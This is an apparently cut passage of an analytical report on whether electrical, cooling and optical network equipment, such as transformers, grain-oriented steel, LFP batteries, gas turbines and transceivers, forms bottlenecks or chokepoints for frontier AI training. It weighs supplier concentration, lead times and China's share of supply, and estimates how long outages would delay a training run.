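# Power, cooling and network equipment as chokepoints for frontier AI training

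## What a training run needs besides chips

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. It lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in one data center or several linked ones. Debate about who could stop or slow such a run has centered on the chips, whose manufacture depends on a handful of firms such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. But the run also needs a grid connection or a power plant, transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment, optical parts and fiber. Some of this equipment is scarce, and a few countries, including China, have most of the factories that make some of it. In *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, the economist Dana Golden complains that security analysts who studied the chip supply chain in detail have paid far less attention to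 power equipment, although AI depends on both.

Shortages alone don't show whether dependence on power, cooling and network equipment gives one state leverage over another's AI program. A shortage may slow everyone equally, and it may barely affect a site that already has its equipment.

### The size of the sites

Analysts usually measure the size of AI data centers by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment. The largest known site in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates its IT power at 1,246 megawatts (MW). New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Cooling and electrical losses add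 20 to 50%, so Colossus 2 probably needs between 1.5 and 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at full load. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

These are outside estimates, often based on the number and size of the fans on a site's cooling equipment. About four in five fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking, from early November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, so either the site or the estimate changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the data cover only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%, and most of the sites are American. The Chinese site that Epoch examined in November, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The trend is less uncertain than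 any single figure. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Electricity

*Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), by three engineers at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a generic plan for delivering power from the grid to the computers. Transmission lines carry the power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that route electricity and isolate faults, then sends it at roughly 12 to 35 kilovolts to a series of identical blocks, or "power pods", each of which serves 2.5 MW of computers in the paper's examples. Inside each pod, a smaller transformer lowers the voltage again. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose electronics and batteries condition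 it and cover short interruptions, and through distribution units to the racks.

| Equipment in the plan of Challa and colleagues | 100 MW site | 500 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers of 250 MVA at the grid connection | none | 4 |
| Transformers of 50 MVA for the campus | 4 | 20 |
| Pod transformers | 40 | 200 |
| Standby generators | 40 | 200 |
| UPS modules | 160 | 800 |
| Power distribution units | 480 | 2,400 |

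Megavolt-amperes (MVA) measure a transformer's capacity and are close to megawatts here. The number of pod transformers and generators grows in proportion to the site's capacity, so a one-gigawatt campus on this plan would need 400 of each. Transformers closer to the grid are fewer and larger, and each group of four includes a spare. The 250-MVA units are large power transformers, which can weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build them to order, and only specialists at a limited number of factories can do steps such as precision winding and drying.

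Grid connection delays have pushed AI companies toward generating power on site, usually with gas turbines beside the data center, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought a 140 MW site online in 122 days this way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program use on-site gas to get around the grid queues. Some sites start on gas and connect to the grid later.

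On-site generation avoids the queue for a grid connection, but it requires turbines, which are also in short supply, and gas for as long as they run. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (June 2026) examines the electrical equipment needed for grid-fed, on-site and off-grid power, and warns that weak supply chains could hold back all three.

Data centers back up their main power supply with generators, usually diesel. These suit emergencies, not months of running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a gigawatt-scale set could reach the US threshold for major air-pollution permits within a few hours. The largest AI sites increasingly install far less backup than their peak load, likely in part because a training run tolerates a pause better than a hospital's or a bank's servers would.

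### Heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and moving air can't carry that much heat away from so small a space. So a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, then passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries it outdoors.

Cooling systems differ most in the last stage, where they release the heat outdoors. In one common arrangement, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat into an outer loop of water that partly evaporates in a cooling tower. Another uses chillers that blow outside air over their coils and so consume little water. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes a design with no chillers. Its racks accept coolant at 40 to 50°C, so outdoor air alone can cool the returning liquid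 to that temperature in large radiators called dry coolers.

A site's cooling method affects which supplies it depends on, as well as its water bill. Cooling towers need water every day. Air-cooled chillers need compressors and refrigerant, while dry cooling needs neither but depends on chips that tolerate warm coolant. Developers have chosen closed loops for at least six of the seven Stargate sites. These loops evaporate no water but cost more to build.

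### Data

Each chip in a training run computes on its own share of the data, and the chips pool their results after every step before starting the next, so one slow server delays all the others. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training campaign on 504 GPUs in South Korea. The eight GPUs inside each server exchange data over short, very fast links, and each server connects to the others through eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports.

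At one network port per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 100,000 ports on its servers alone, not counting the links between switches. Except over short distances, network links run on optical fiber, with a plug-in module called a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. A large site therefore buys a very large number of transceivers.

Fiber also connects sites to one another. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, with Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as the leading cases. Epoch's researchers guessed that single sites would stay large enough to make this optional for about two years. Later, it may be hard to avoid. Ostrovsky notes that a frontier run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, and the largest US power plant has a capacity of about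 7 GW.

### Where the power and the money go

Epoch AI estimates that a site full of Nvidia's GB200 servers draws 2.44 watts at peak load for every watt that reaches a GPU. The GPUs take about 41% of the site's power, the other parts of the servers 22%, and switches and other computing equipment 9%. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take the rest, a little over a quarter.

Epoch models the cost of a site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Bernstein's breakdown, in which GPUs make up 39% of the total and networking 13%. Mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of the total, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers,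 and about 4% each for UPS equipment and cooling.

The parts that can delay a site make up a small share of its cost. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. At Bernstein's prices, all the transformers for such a site cost about $175 million. An owner who could avoid a one-year delay by paying double or triple for transformers would save money overall. When owners wait anyway, it is because suppliers have no more units to sell in time, and a higher price only changes which buyer gets the next one.

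### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is an input in short supply that slows everyone, whether or not any one party controls it. A chokepoint is an input with few suppliers and no quick substitute, so whoever controls it can stop or delay others. News coverage often treats the two as the same, but the difference determines whether anyone can use a shortage against others. Four tests help to tell them apart.

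Concentration, meaning how much of the supply comes from a few firms or countries, proves little on its own about whether an input is a chokepoint, because it also matters who controls those firms. The queue for a grid connection, for example, is as tight a bottleneck as any in the United States, and a given site often has just one utility to ask. But no foreign government runs the queue, so it gives a hostile state no leverage, though it might give the US government some.

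The third test is how fast buyers can find a substitute, since most things have one eventually. Golden imagines a 2027 crisis in which China stops selling metals to the West. The price of copper leaps, then falls back within weeks because traders with enough cash find copper elsewhere and mines become worth opening. But gallium, which is used in efficient power electronics, comes almost entirely from China as a by-product of aluminum production, and Golden argues that no amount of money would replace it in the medium term.

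The remaining test is how long the buyer can wait, and frontier AI developers cannot wait long. The record for site power is doubling every ten months, so a site planned to match the record will have half the leader's power if it opens ten months late. A utility replacing an old transformer on a planned schedule can tolerate a delay that would ruin an AI company's plans.

Large power transformers are hard to replace with other equipment and slow to obtain. Whether they are a chokepoint for a particular buyer then depends on whether one unfriendly government controls a large enough share of the factories. *Electrotech Moneyball*, a 2026 paper on grid hardware from the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, argues mainly for sorting components this way, because their risks differ and treating the whole supply chain as one emergency would paralyze the construction that the policy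 is meant to protect.

### Building a site and running one

The tests give different results depending on what the equipment is for. A building dependency is something an owner needs to construct or expand a data center, such as a new transformer. An operating dependency is something the site needs every minute it runs, such as electricity or cooling. A transformer is a building dependency while it is on order. Once it carries current, the site depends on it to operate but needs no further deliveries from the factory.

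An adversary can also exploit a dependency through disruption or compromise. Disruption means stopping or delaying it, whether by withholding supply, by physical damage (as when Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026) or by cyberattack. Compromise means tampering with equipment to enable later spying or sabotage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists theft of model weights, sabotage and covert access among the forms compromise could take at an AI site. The owner notices a disruption at once, because the power is off or the shipment hasn't come, but compromise works only while it stays hidden. It also requires access to the equipment or its software, before or after delivery. A country with plenty of other suppliers could therefore be safe from a cut-off and still have reason to worry about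 the equipment it has already installed.

### Why an interruption usually costs only time

Training software saves a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Each checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the optimizer state, a running record the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment. When something breaks, the operators isolate the fault and resume from the latest checkpoint, losing only the work done since then.

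Developers built this machinery for the ordinary breakdowns that are constant at this scale. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, in the 54 days of training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025) cites this as typical of the problem. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that an earlier large run restarted more than 105 times, in some cases after overheating or a power failure. In the Korean campaign, checkpoints came about every 2.2 hours and each failure lost 0.98 hours of work on average. That is close to half the interval, as expected if failures happen at random.

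Recovering from checkpoints wastes more GPU time as clusters grow. At 32,000 GPUs, it wastes about 3 to 5%, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). At 100,000 GPUs, a failure would occur roughly every 18 minutes and stall the whole job for about 10 minutes, leaving only 44% of the time for useful training. Engineers have responded with software that avoids stopping every machine when one fails. For instance, the system in *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps in a replacement without restarting the job or repeating the work since the last checkpoint.

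Now take a run that needs 100 days and saves a checkpoint every four hours, at a site that loses power for three days on day 40. The delay has three parts:

delay = length of outage + work since the last checkpoint + time to restart

A 72-hour outage, plus an average of two hours of lost work and an hour to restart, delays the run by 75 hours, so it finishes on about day 103. The checkpoint interval accounts for more of the delay when the outage is short, and for very little of it when the outage lasts days.

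Suppose instead that the site loses a piece of equipment it can't run without, has no spare, and faces a lead time (the time from order to delivery) of 18 months. The checkpoint is still usable and the formula still holds, but its first term is now 18 months, so a run that should have taken a little over three months finishes more than a year and a half after it began. The owner can shorten the delay, for example by borrowing a unit from another project or running on part of the site. If four-fifths of the capacity survives and speed falls in proportion, a run with 50 days left needs about 62. The owner can also copy the checkpoint, which is a set of files, and continue at another site that has enough free chips, so a company with three campuses is better placed than a company with one giant campus. An accident or attacker would have to destroy every usable checkpoint as well to end the run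 rather than delay it.

### The same shortage at a running site and a planned one

*Short circuit* (Bazilian and Baker, January 2026) describes two new data centers in Silicon Valley that stood finished but idle because the equipment to supply them with electricity wasn't available. The same shortage would not have affected an older data center nearby, because its transformers were already in place. A halt in transformer sales affects a running site only when a unit fails and no spares are left, or when the owner wants to expand.

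For planned sites, long lead times that are known in advance are mostly a planning problem, at least for companies rich enough to order equipment before they have a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that construction takes between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt. If a site takes two years to build and its transformers take three years to arrive, an owner who orders them when construction starts opens a year late, but ordering a year earlier avoids the delay. A sudden cut-off does more harm because it cancels orders that owners have already built their schedules around.

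By contrast, an interruption to gas, grid power or cooling water stops a running site immediately but has little effect on one that won't open until 2028, if supply has recovered by then.

Most of the largest campuses are already running and still being built, since their owners open them in stages. Epoch expects New Carlisle to grow from 1,037 MW to 1,925 MW by 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW that year. If the supply of new transformers to such an owner stopped tomorrow, it would keep training models in the halls already running but could not expand the site. If rivals kept doubling the record size every ten months, a site that held the record at the cut-off would be half the size of the largest site ten months later.

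## Who makes the electrical equipment

The United States gets most of its large transformers, switchgear and gas turbines from American, European, Japanese and South Korean companies, and many of the transformers come from factories in Mexico. China is much stronger in lithium batteries, steel for transformer cores and small transformers. A halt in Chinese sales would therefore seriously affect only some parts of a new data center.

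### The wait for a transformer

*Making the Connection* (2025), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, put the average lead time for power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, ten weeks less than in the previous quarter. This is the figure journalists most often cite for the shortage. Lead times averaged 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to grid voltage (Power Magazine's account of the survey gives 144), and 44 weeks for switchgear. Wood Mackenzie's earlier *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gave about 50 weeks for transformers in 2021 and 120 in 2024, so most of the increase happened between those years.

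The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives Wood Mackenzie's 128-week average alongside a delivery time of 24 to 30 months before the boom. The older range probably describes only big units, which now take three to five years, while Wood Mackenzie averages over many sizes. Comparing the two figures would hide the increase, since 128 weeks is about 29 months, but each series on its own shows a steep rise.

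The average is also a year and a half old, though writers still quote it as current. Newer figures show little improvement. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), from November, gives almost the same average, 2.5 years. Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, reports that the US Department of Energy's range is three to four years for large units serving substations and power plants.

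Rising demand explains most of this. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand for substation transformers rose 116% and demand for generator step-up units rose 274%. Power transformer prices rose about 75%. Production hasn't caught up because a new factory takes two to three years to build and owners who remember earlier busts are wary of expanding. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Some orders may be duplicates, since buyers who fear a shortage book the same unit with several makers.

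The queue also favors buyers with the most capital, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have filled their main production lines for three to four years. Customers hold a place by paying in advance, and the largest technology companies reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site.

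### Eight thousand Chinese transformers

US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie. Articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* spread the count. US dependence on these imports appears to have grown fivefold in three years.

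Import values are evidence against that reading. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that the United States bought $3.6 billion of goods from China in 2025 under the customs heading that contains transformers. The coalition campaigns for tariffs, so it has no reason to play down Chinese sales. Even if all that money had gone on the 8,000 units, they would have cost $450,000 each on average, and a large power transformer costs several million. The true average must be lower, because the heading also covers converters and similar equipment. Most of the 8,000 were therefore fairly small.

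China's share of imports under the heading, by value, fell from about 27% in 2020 to 10% in 2025, while total imports more than doubled to $35.4 billion. Imports from China fell from about $4.3 billion to $3.6 billion.

China's worldwide transformer exports are also mostly small units. The commentator Powell, in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions*, puts them at 64.6 billion yuan in 2025, with an average unit price of about 205,000 yuan ($29,000). That is about 315,000 transformers, most of which would serve a street or a workshop. Powell says Chinese makers have about half of the world market.

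The coalition suspects that Chinese goods also reach the United States through Southeast Asia. Chinese exports under the heading to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and US imports from Vietnam rose by about as much. The similar increases may reflect rerouting, but Vietnam was also building its own factories and grid. If every item from Vietnam and Thailand were actually Chinese, China's share in 2025 would have been about 25% instead of 10%.

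Transformer size makes more difference than routing. China supplies over half of US imports of low-voltage transformers, according to *Power Surge*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. But the shortage is worst for transformers of 100 MVA and above, which only the larger of Challa and colleagues' two example sites needs.

Data centers may depend on China for these large transformers more than the national figures suggest. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Boucher explains in SolarQuarter's *US Bulk Power Equipment Import Restrictions Could Deepen Transformer Supply Shortages* (2026) that American utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since a 2020 federal order, while some data center developers turned to them to shorten the wait. Knuhtsen and colleagues agree, describing brokers who represent Chinese makers and large technology companies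 that buy directly, though few admit it. Customs statistics can't show how common this is, because they don't record what a transformer is for.

Imports cover about 80% of US demand for large power transformers and about half of demand for the distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings. Mexico supplies 34% of imports by value when the Climate Leadership Council counts transformers alone, but only about 18% when converters are included. The biggest sources of high-power units are Canada, Mexico and South Korea. *Transformer Orders in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) names GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric as the makers winning orders in 2026. Germany's Siemens Energy and Prolec, which has large plants in Mexico, are also major producers. American-made transformers cost an estimated 10 to 25% more than imported ones, according to *Solving the Gridlock*, a survey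 of grid hardware by the energy institute RMI. An AI company could easily absorb that premium, but it is a serious expense for a utility.

### Steel for the cores

A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetizes easily in one direction and so wastes little energy. Golden puts China's share of world output of this steel at 56% and the US share at 12.5%. Cleveland-Cliffs, in Ohio, is the only producer in North America. It can make 240,000 tons a year, while North America uses an estimated 489,000.

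North America therefore imports about half of this steel even when Cleveland-Cliffs runs at full capacity. It could buy from suppliers outside China, such as Nippon Steel in Japan or POSCO in South Korea. But if 240,000 tons is 12.5% of the world total, producers outside China and the United States make only about 600,000 tons. The North American gap of 249,000 tons is two-fifths of that, and European, Japanese and Korean transformer makers need the same steel. This rough estimate, which treats a plant's capacity as its output, suggests that if China stopped supplying the steel, only some buyers could get enough.

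The gap also excludes steel inside transformers that arrive finished from overseas. A transformer made in Korea or Mexico counts as non-Chinese in the trade data, even if its core contains Chinese steel. The Climate Leadership Council worries that China could extend export controls to foreign products with Chinese inputs, as it briefly tried to do with rare earths.

Amorphous metal, an alloy that wastes less energy, can replace the steel in some transformer designs, but RMI counts only one US supplier. Other parts cause delays even when China isn't involved. Buyers are now quoted waits of three to five years for tap-changer bushings from Reinhausen, a German firm, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The tap changer adjusts a transformer's voltage, and the transformer can't ship without the bushings.

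### Switchgear, backup power and batteries

Switchgear comes from more places than transformers do. The United States imported $21.7 billion of it in 2025, up from $12.3 billion in 2020. Mexico supplied 40% of the 2025 total, Canada 9%, and Germany and China 6% each. China's share had fallen from 14% in 2020. The coalition checked whether Chinese switchgear might be entering the United States through Mexico and concluded that it wasn't, because Mexico exported about 90 times as much to the United States as it imported from China. Chinese suppliers may still have a share close to 30% in a few product categories.

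Even so, supply is tight, and some makers have sold out of switchgear through 2028. Much of the new demand comes from data centers. At Hubbell, an American manufacturer, sales to data centers rose more than 80% in a year, while sales to utilities slowed somewhat (Penrod 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

The market for uninterruptible power supplies is less concentrated. The five largest makers have about 40% of the world market, according to The Machine Behind AI, though this is an anonymous website and weak evidence. Four of the five are Western or Japanese-owned (Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Eaton and the ABB/Hitachi businesses), and the fifth is Huawei.

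Lead-acid batteries still meet about 90% of US demand for uninterruptible power supplies, and they need antimony, a metal whose export China has restricted. Lithium-ion batteries are used for larger jobs, such as smoothing the swings in power that training causes. They also let a site connect to the grid sooner if its owner agrees to draw less at peak hours. By value, China supplied 44% of US lithium-ion imports in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 59% in 2025.

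China's position is stronger further up the supply chain. Storage systems mostly use lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, which are cheap and durable. Factories in China make more than 98% of those cells and 99% of the cathode material inside them. By early 2026, American plants could assemble about 70 gigawatt-hours of storage systems a year, ten times as much as in 2023. They make about a third of the cells the United States uses, but they rely on Chinese cathode material. Ford is converting a Kentucky plant to make LFP cells with technology licensed from CATL, the largest Chinese maker.

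An AI company could buy nickel-based cells instead. They cost roughly 50% more to make, which it could easily afford, but China also refines 68% of the world's nickel, 73% of its cobalt and about 90% of its battery-grade graphite.

### Power electronics

Power electronics are semiconductor devices that convert and control electricity. Data centers use them in power supplies, uninterruptible power supplies and cooling drives. Advanced versions use silicon carbide or gallium nitride instead of silicon, because these materials handle higher voltages and waste less energy as heat.

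Nvidia's next racks will need more of them. Today's racks distribute power at 54 volts. Golden explains that at a megawatt per rack, this would take over 200 kilograms of copper bars in each rack, so Nvidia plans to bring 800-volt direct current to the racks from 2027. The companies building such systems include Delta and LiteOn of Taiwan, Schneider, Eaton, Vertiv and Flex. The chip suppliers include Infineon, onsemi, STMicroelectronics, ROHM and the Chinese firm Innoscience. No Chinese supplier dominates any of these products, but China does dominate the supply of gallium.

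The same devices make solid-state transformers possible. These use fast electronic switches in place of most of the iron and copper in a conventional transformer, and they can be up to 14 times smaller. They contain almost no grain-oriented steel, and the first commercial units are reaching customers this year. But they need advanced magnets, of which China makes over 85%, and gallium, unless the designer uses silicon carbide throughout. Switching to them to avoid the steel shortage therefore means depending on a supply chain that China controls more tightly.

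### Gas turbines and on-site generation

Three companies dominate the supply of large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi in Japan. GE Vernova's backlog reached 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Mitsubishi's is about five years long. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) found waiting lists of four to seven years for new turbines. Queues for a grid connection exceed five years in some regions, so a data center owner who orders a large turbine today to avoid the grid queue may wait just as long.

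On-site power helps those who ordered turbines early or can use smaller machines. Chevron ordered seven GE Vernova turbines roughly two years before it signed a deal to supply Microsoft with power from them, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*. The strategy is concentrated among large projects. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reports that sites with on-site or mixed power make up under 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity.

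A data center that generates its own power still needs transformers. In the gas-powered design that Newkirk and colleagues modeled, one transformer raises the generator's output to 34.5 kilovolts to carry it across the campus, and others lower the voltage at the computer halls. The owner avoids only the largest transformers, the ones at the grid connection.

Fuel supply can also cause delays. The developers of a campus for Oracle in New Mexico planned two gas plants, and the application for one of them listed 34 turbines from GE and Mitsubishi "depending on availability for purchase". After trouble over air permits, they switched in April 2026 to fuel cells made by Bloom Energy. The fuel cells also need gas from a pipeline, and federal regulators ordered a full review of that pipeline in May. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues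 now expect first power in 2029.

Solar panels with batteries may be quicker than waiting for gas turbines. Newkirk and colleagues compared them with gas and the grid across the continental United States, including the value of computing lost during construction. Solar with batteries on a direct-current system was the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if turbines arrived sooner than they do now. They assumed LFP batteries, so avoiding the turbine queue this way would depend on the product in which China is most dominant.

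### Are half of 2026's data centers late?

In spring 2026, news outlets began reporting that almost half of the US data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation, largely because of shortages of electrical equipment. The claim is based on an estimate by Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data firm that tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW. The firm estimated that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 worldwide, not just in the US, was unlikely to open by the end of the year. Of the 16 GW due, builders had started on only about 5 GW, and the other 11 GW had only been announced.

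On April 1 Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 12 GW was due. Tom's Hardware then ran a headline saying that half of planned builds "have been delayed or canceled". But Sightline had forecast delays, and it had counted nine cancellations by the time Latitude Media published *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. The July report that Patrizio describes, from a firm called Currence, has the same 777 sites and gigawatt figures as Sightline's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

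Knuhtsen and colleagues think that Sightline's sample leans toward publicly announced megaprojects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule. They found more than 5 GW under construction in satellite images of sites belonging to the two largest technology companies alone. Their forecast of the capacity that the big companies will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. However, they sell that forecast and outsiders can't inspect the data, so their evidence isn't conclusive either.

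Sightline's own figures make the delays less alarming. If half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open in 2026. That would be more than in 2025, when a record of nearly 6 GW opened, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Sightline lists power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition as causes of delay, but doesn't divide the delays among them. A single project can be delayed for several reasons. A developer in New Jersey promised the first 50 MW of a data center in four months, but the building took ten or eleven. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, about a third of the delay, and installation then took longer than planned. Many projects in the "announced" group had no financing and had never ordered a transformer, so a shortage of transformers can't have delayed them directly.

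Counting late projects probably understates the harm from the shortage. A developer who knows that transformers take three years to arrive will announce an opening date three years away, so the project won't count as late.

### The four tests, class by class

The table applies three of the tests to a buyer in the United States.

| Equipment | Concentration | Who controls supply | Substitutes | Result |
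|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | A few large makers | Mostly US, Japanese, German and South Korean firms | Other makers, refurbished units | Bottleneck |
| Low-voltage transformers | China over half of US imports | Many Chinese firms | US and Mexican factories | Mild chokepoint |
| Transformer steel | China 56% of output | China, then Japan, South Korea and the US | Allied steel, amorphous metal | Bottleneck, chokepoint for some buyers |
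| Switchgear | Low | US and European firms, many in Mexico | Many suppliers | Bottleneck |
| LFP storage batteries | China 98% of cells | Chinese firms | Costlier nickel-based cells | Chokepoint |
| Gas turbines | Three main makers | US, German and Japanese firms | Fuel cells, small turbines, solar with batteries | Bottleneck |
| Gallium for power electronics | China about 99% | Chinese firms | Silicon carbide in many uses | Chokepoint |

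The remaining test, how long the buyer can wait, gives the same result for every row, because a company racing to open a record-size site can't wait for any of this equipment.

Batteries are the clearest chokepoint among the finished goods, but a site with a firm grid connection or turbines can run without large-scale storage. Losing the batteries would remove a quicker way to power a site. Large transformers are a weakness because AI developers have come to rely on so many Chinese units. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's campus at Abilene, has refurbished transformers from closed power plants as a stopgap.

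The US government may cut off some of this supply before China's does. Executive Order 14420, of August 2026, lets the energy secretary ban Chinese-controlled equipment from the bulk power system, and the implementing rules are due by December 24, according to the law firm Orrick's *Executive Order Restricts U.S. Imports of Certain Bulk-Power System Equipment* (2026). How far the order applies to data centers is still unclear.

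### China as maker and user

China has few of these problems at home. It is a leading producer of transformers and the main producer of the steel and the batteries, and it builds far more power plants than it needs for computing. Its data centers used 166 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.7% of the country's electricity, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. That is an average of about 19 GW. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would add less than 0.1% to national consumption.

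The commission expects Chinese data centers to use at most 4.6% of the country's electricity by 2030, against up to 9% in the United States. China's coal plants run at only 55% of capacity on average, and the country is still building more. Natural gas generates about 2% of China's electricity, so the queue for Western gas turbines hardly affects its power supply.

A national surplus doesn't guarantee power at a particular site, and the commission mentions reliability problems in China's own transmission and distribution. The surplus has also never had to meet demand on the American scale. Over five years, the four leading US technology companies spent 8.5 times as much on capital projects as the seven leading Chinese ones. With enough chips, Chinese companies would put far more load on the grid than they do now, but they would buy the transformers they needed from domestic factories.

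## Who makes the optics, fiber and cooling equipment

Apart from batteries and a few materials, the electrical equipment for an American data center comes mostly from friendly countries, but the network equipment does not. Chinese firms make about two thirds of the world's optical transceivers, which every large training run needs.

### Why training needs so many transceivers

A frontier model is too big for one GPU's memory, so a group of GPUs holds each copy. After every training step, the groups average their gradients over the network. A gradient lists how the model's error changes with each parameter.

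The standard method passes pieces of the gradient around a ring of GPUs. For a large ring, the time it takes is roughly

averaging time = 2 × gradient data per GPU ÷ network speed per GPU

Suppose a GPU holds 4 gigabytes of gradient data and has a 400-gigabit port, which carries 50 gigabytes a second. Averaging the gradients with other GPUs takes 0.16 seconds. If the computing takes one second, the whole step takes 1.16 seconds. At half the network speed it takes 1.32 seconds, and the run lasts 14% longer. Training software avoids part of this delay by averaging some of the data while the chips compute.

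The links between switches multiply the number of transceivers. In a network that keeps its full speed through three layers of switches, each GPU port needs three links, with up to two transceivers each. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need up to 600,000 transceivers, though copper on the first link and modules that serve two ports reduce that number.

A missing batch of transceivers can leave a billion dollars' worth of GPUs idle, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). That is true of GPUs with no link to the rest of the cluster, but an owner who has most of the transceivers can instead put fewer links in the upper layers of the network and accept a slower training run.

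### The Chinese share of the market

Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) counts more than 42 million data center modules of 400 gigabits per second or faster shipped in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. Vallo, of Yole Group, gives more than 55 million for what looks like the same category in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*. The two firms' revenue estimates nearly match, so they probably count modules differently. Both firms reported steep growth, which continued in 2026, when makers shipped nearly 20 million modules in one quarter, up 145% from a year earlier, according to Lightwave's *Cignal AI says hyperscaler investment is “radically” reshaping the optical components market*. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts 2025 sales of modules used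 in AI at $16.5 billion.

Chinese firms supply nearly two thirds of optical modules and take about 60% of the revenue, by Counterpoint's estimate. Innolight leads with about 27% of revenue, followed by the American company Coherent with 17% and China's Eoptolink in third. Fewer firms make the fastest modules, which are used in AI clusters. Innolight and Eoptolink together hold more than 60% of the market for 800 gigabits and above, according to figures from the research firm LightCounting in The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*. TrendForce estimates on the trade site I-Connect007 put Chinese makers' share of contract manufacturing capacity at about 56% in 2026, with three exporters to North America holding 46% between them.

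These market shares are by company and don't separate output made in Thailand from output made in China, which is the breakdown an American planner would most want. Innolight and Eoptolink have built high-volume lines in Thailand, where they do much of the final assembly and testing for American customers. A ban on exports from China wouldn't automatically stop a Thai factory, although Beijing could pressure the parent company, and the factory may need parts from China.

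### Dependence in both directions

Chinese transceiver makers can't easily get some of their parts domestically. Innolight and Eoptolink rely on the American companies Broadcom and Marvell for digital signal processors, the chips that clean up the electrical signal and correct errors. The fast lasers come mainly from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan.

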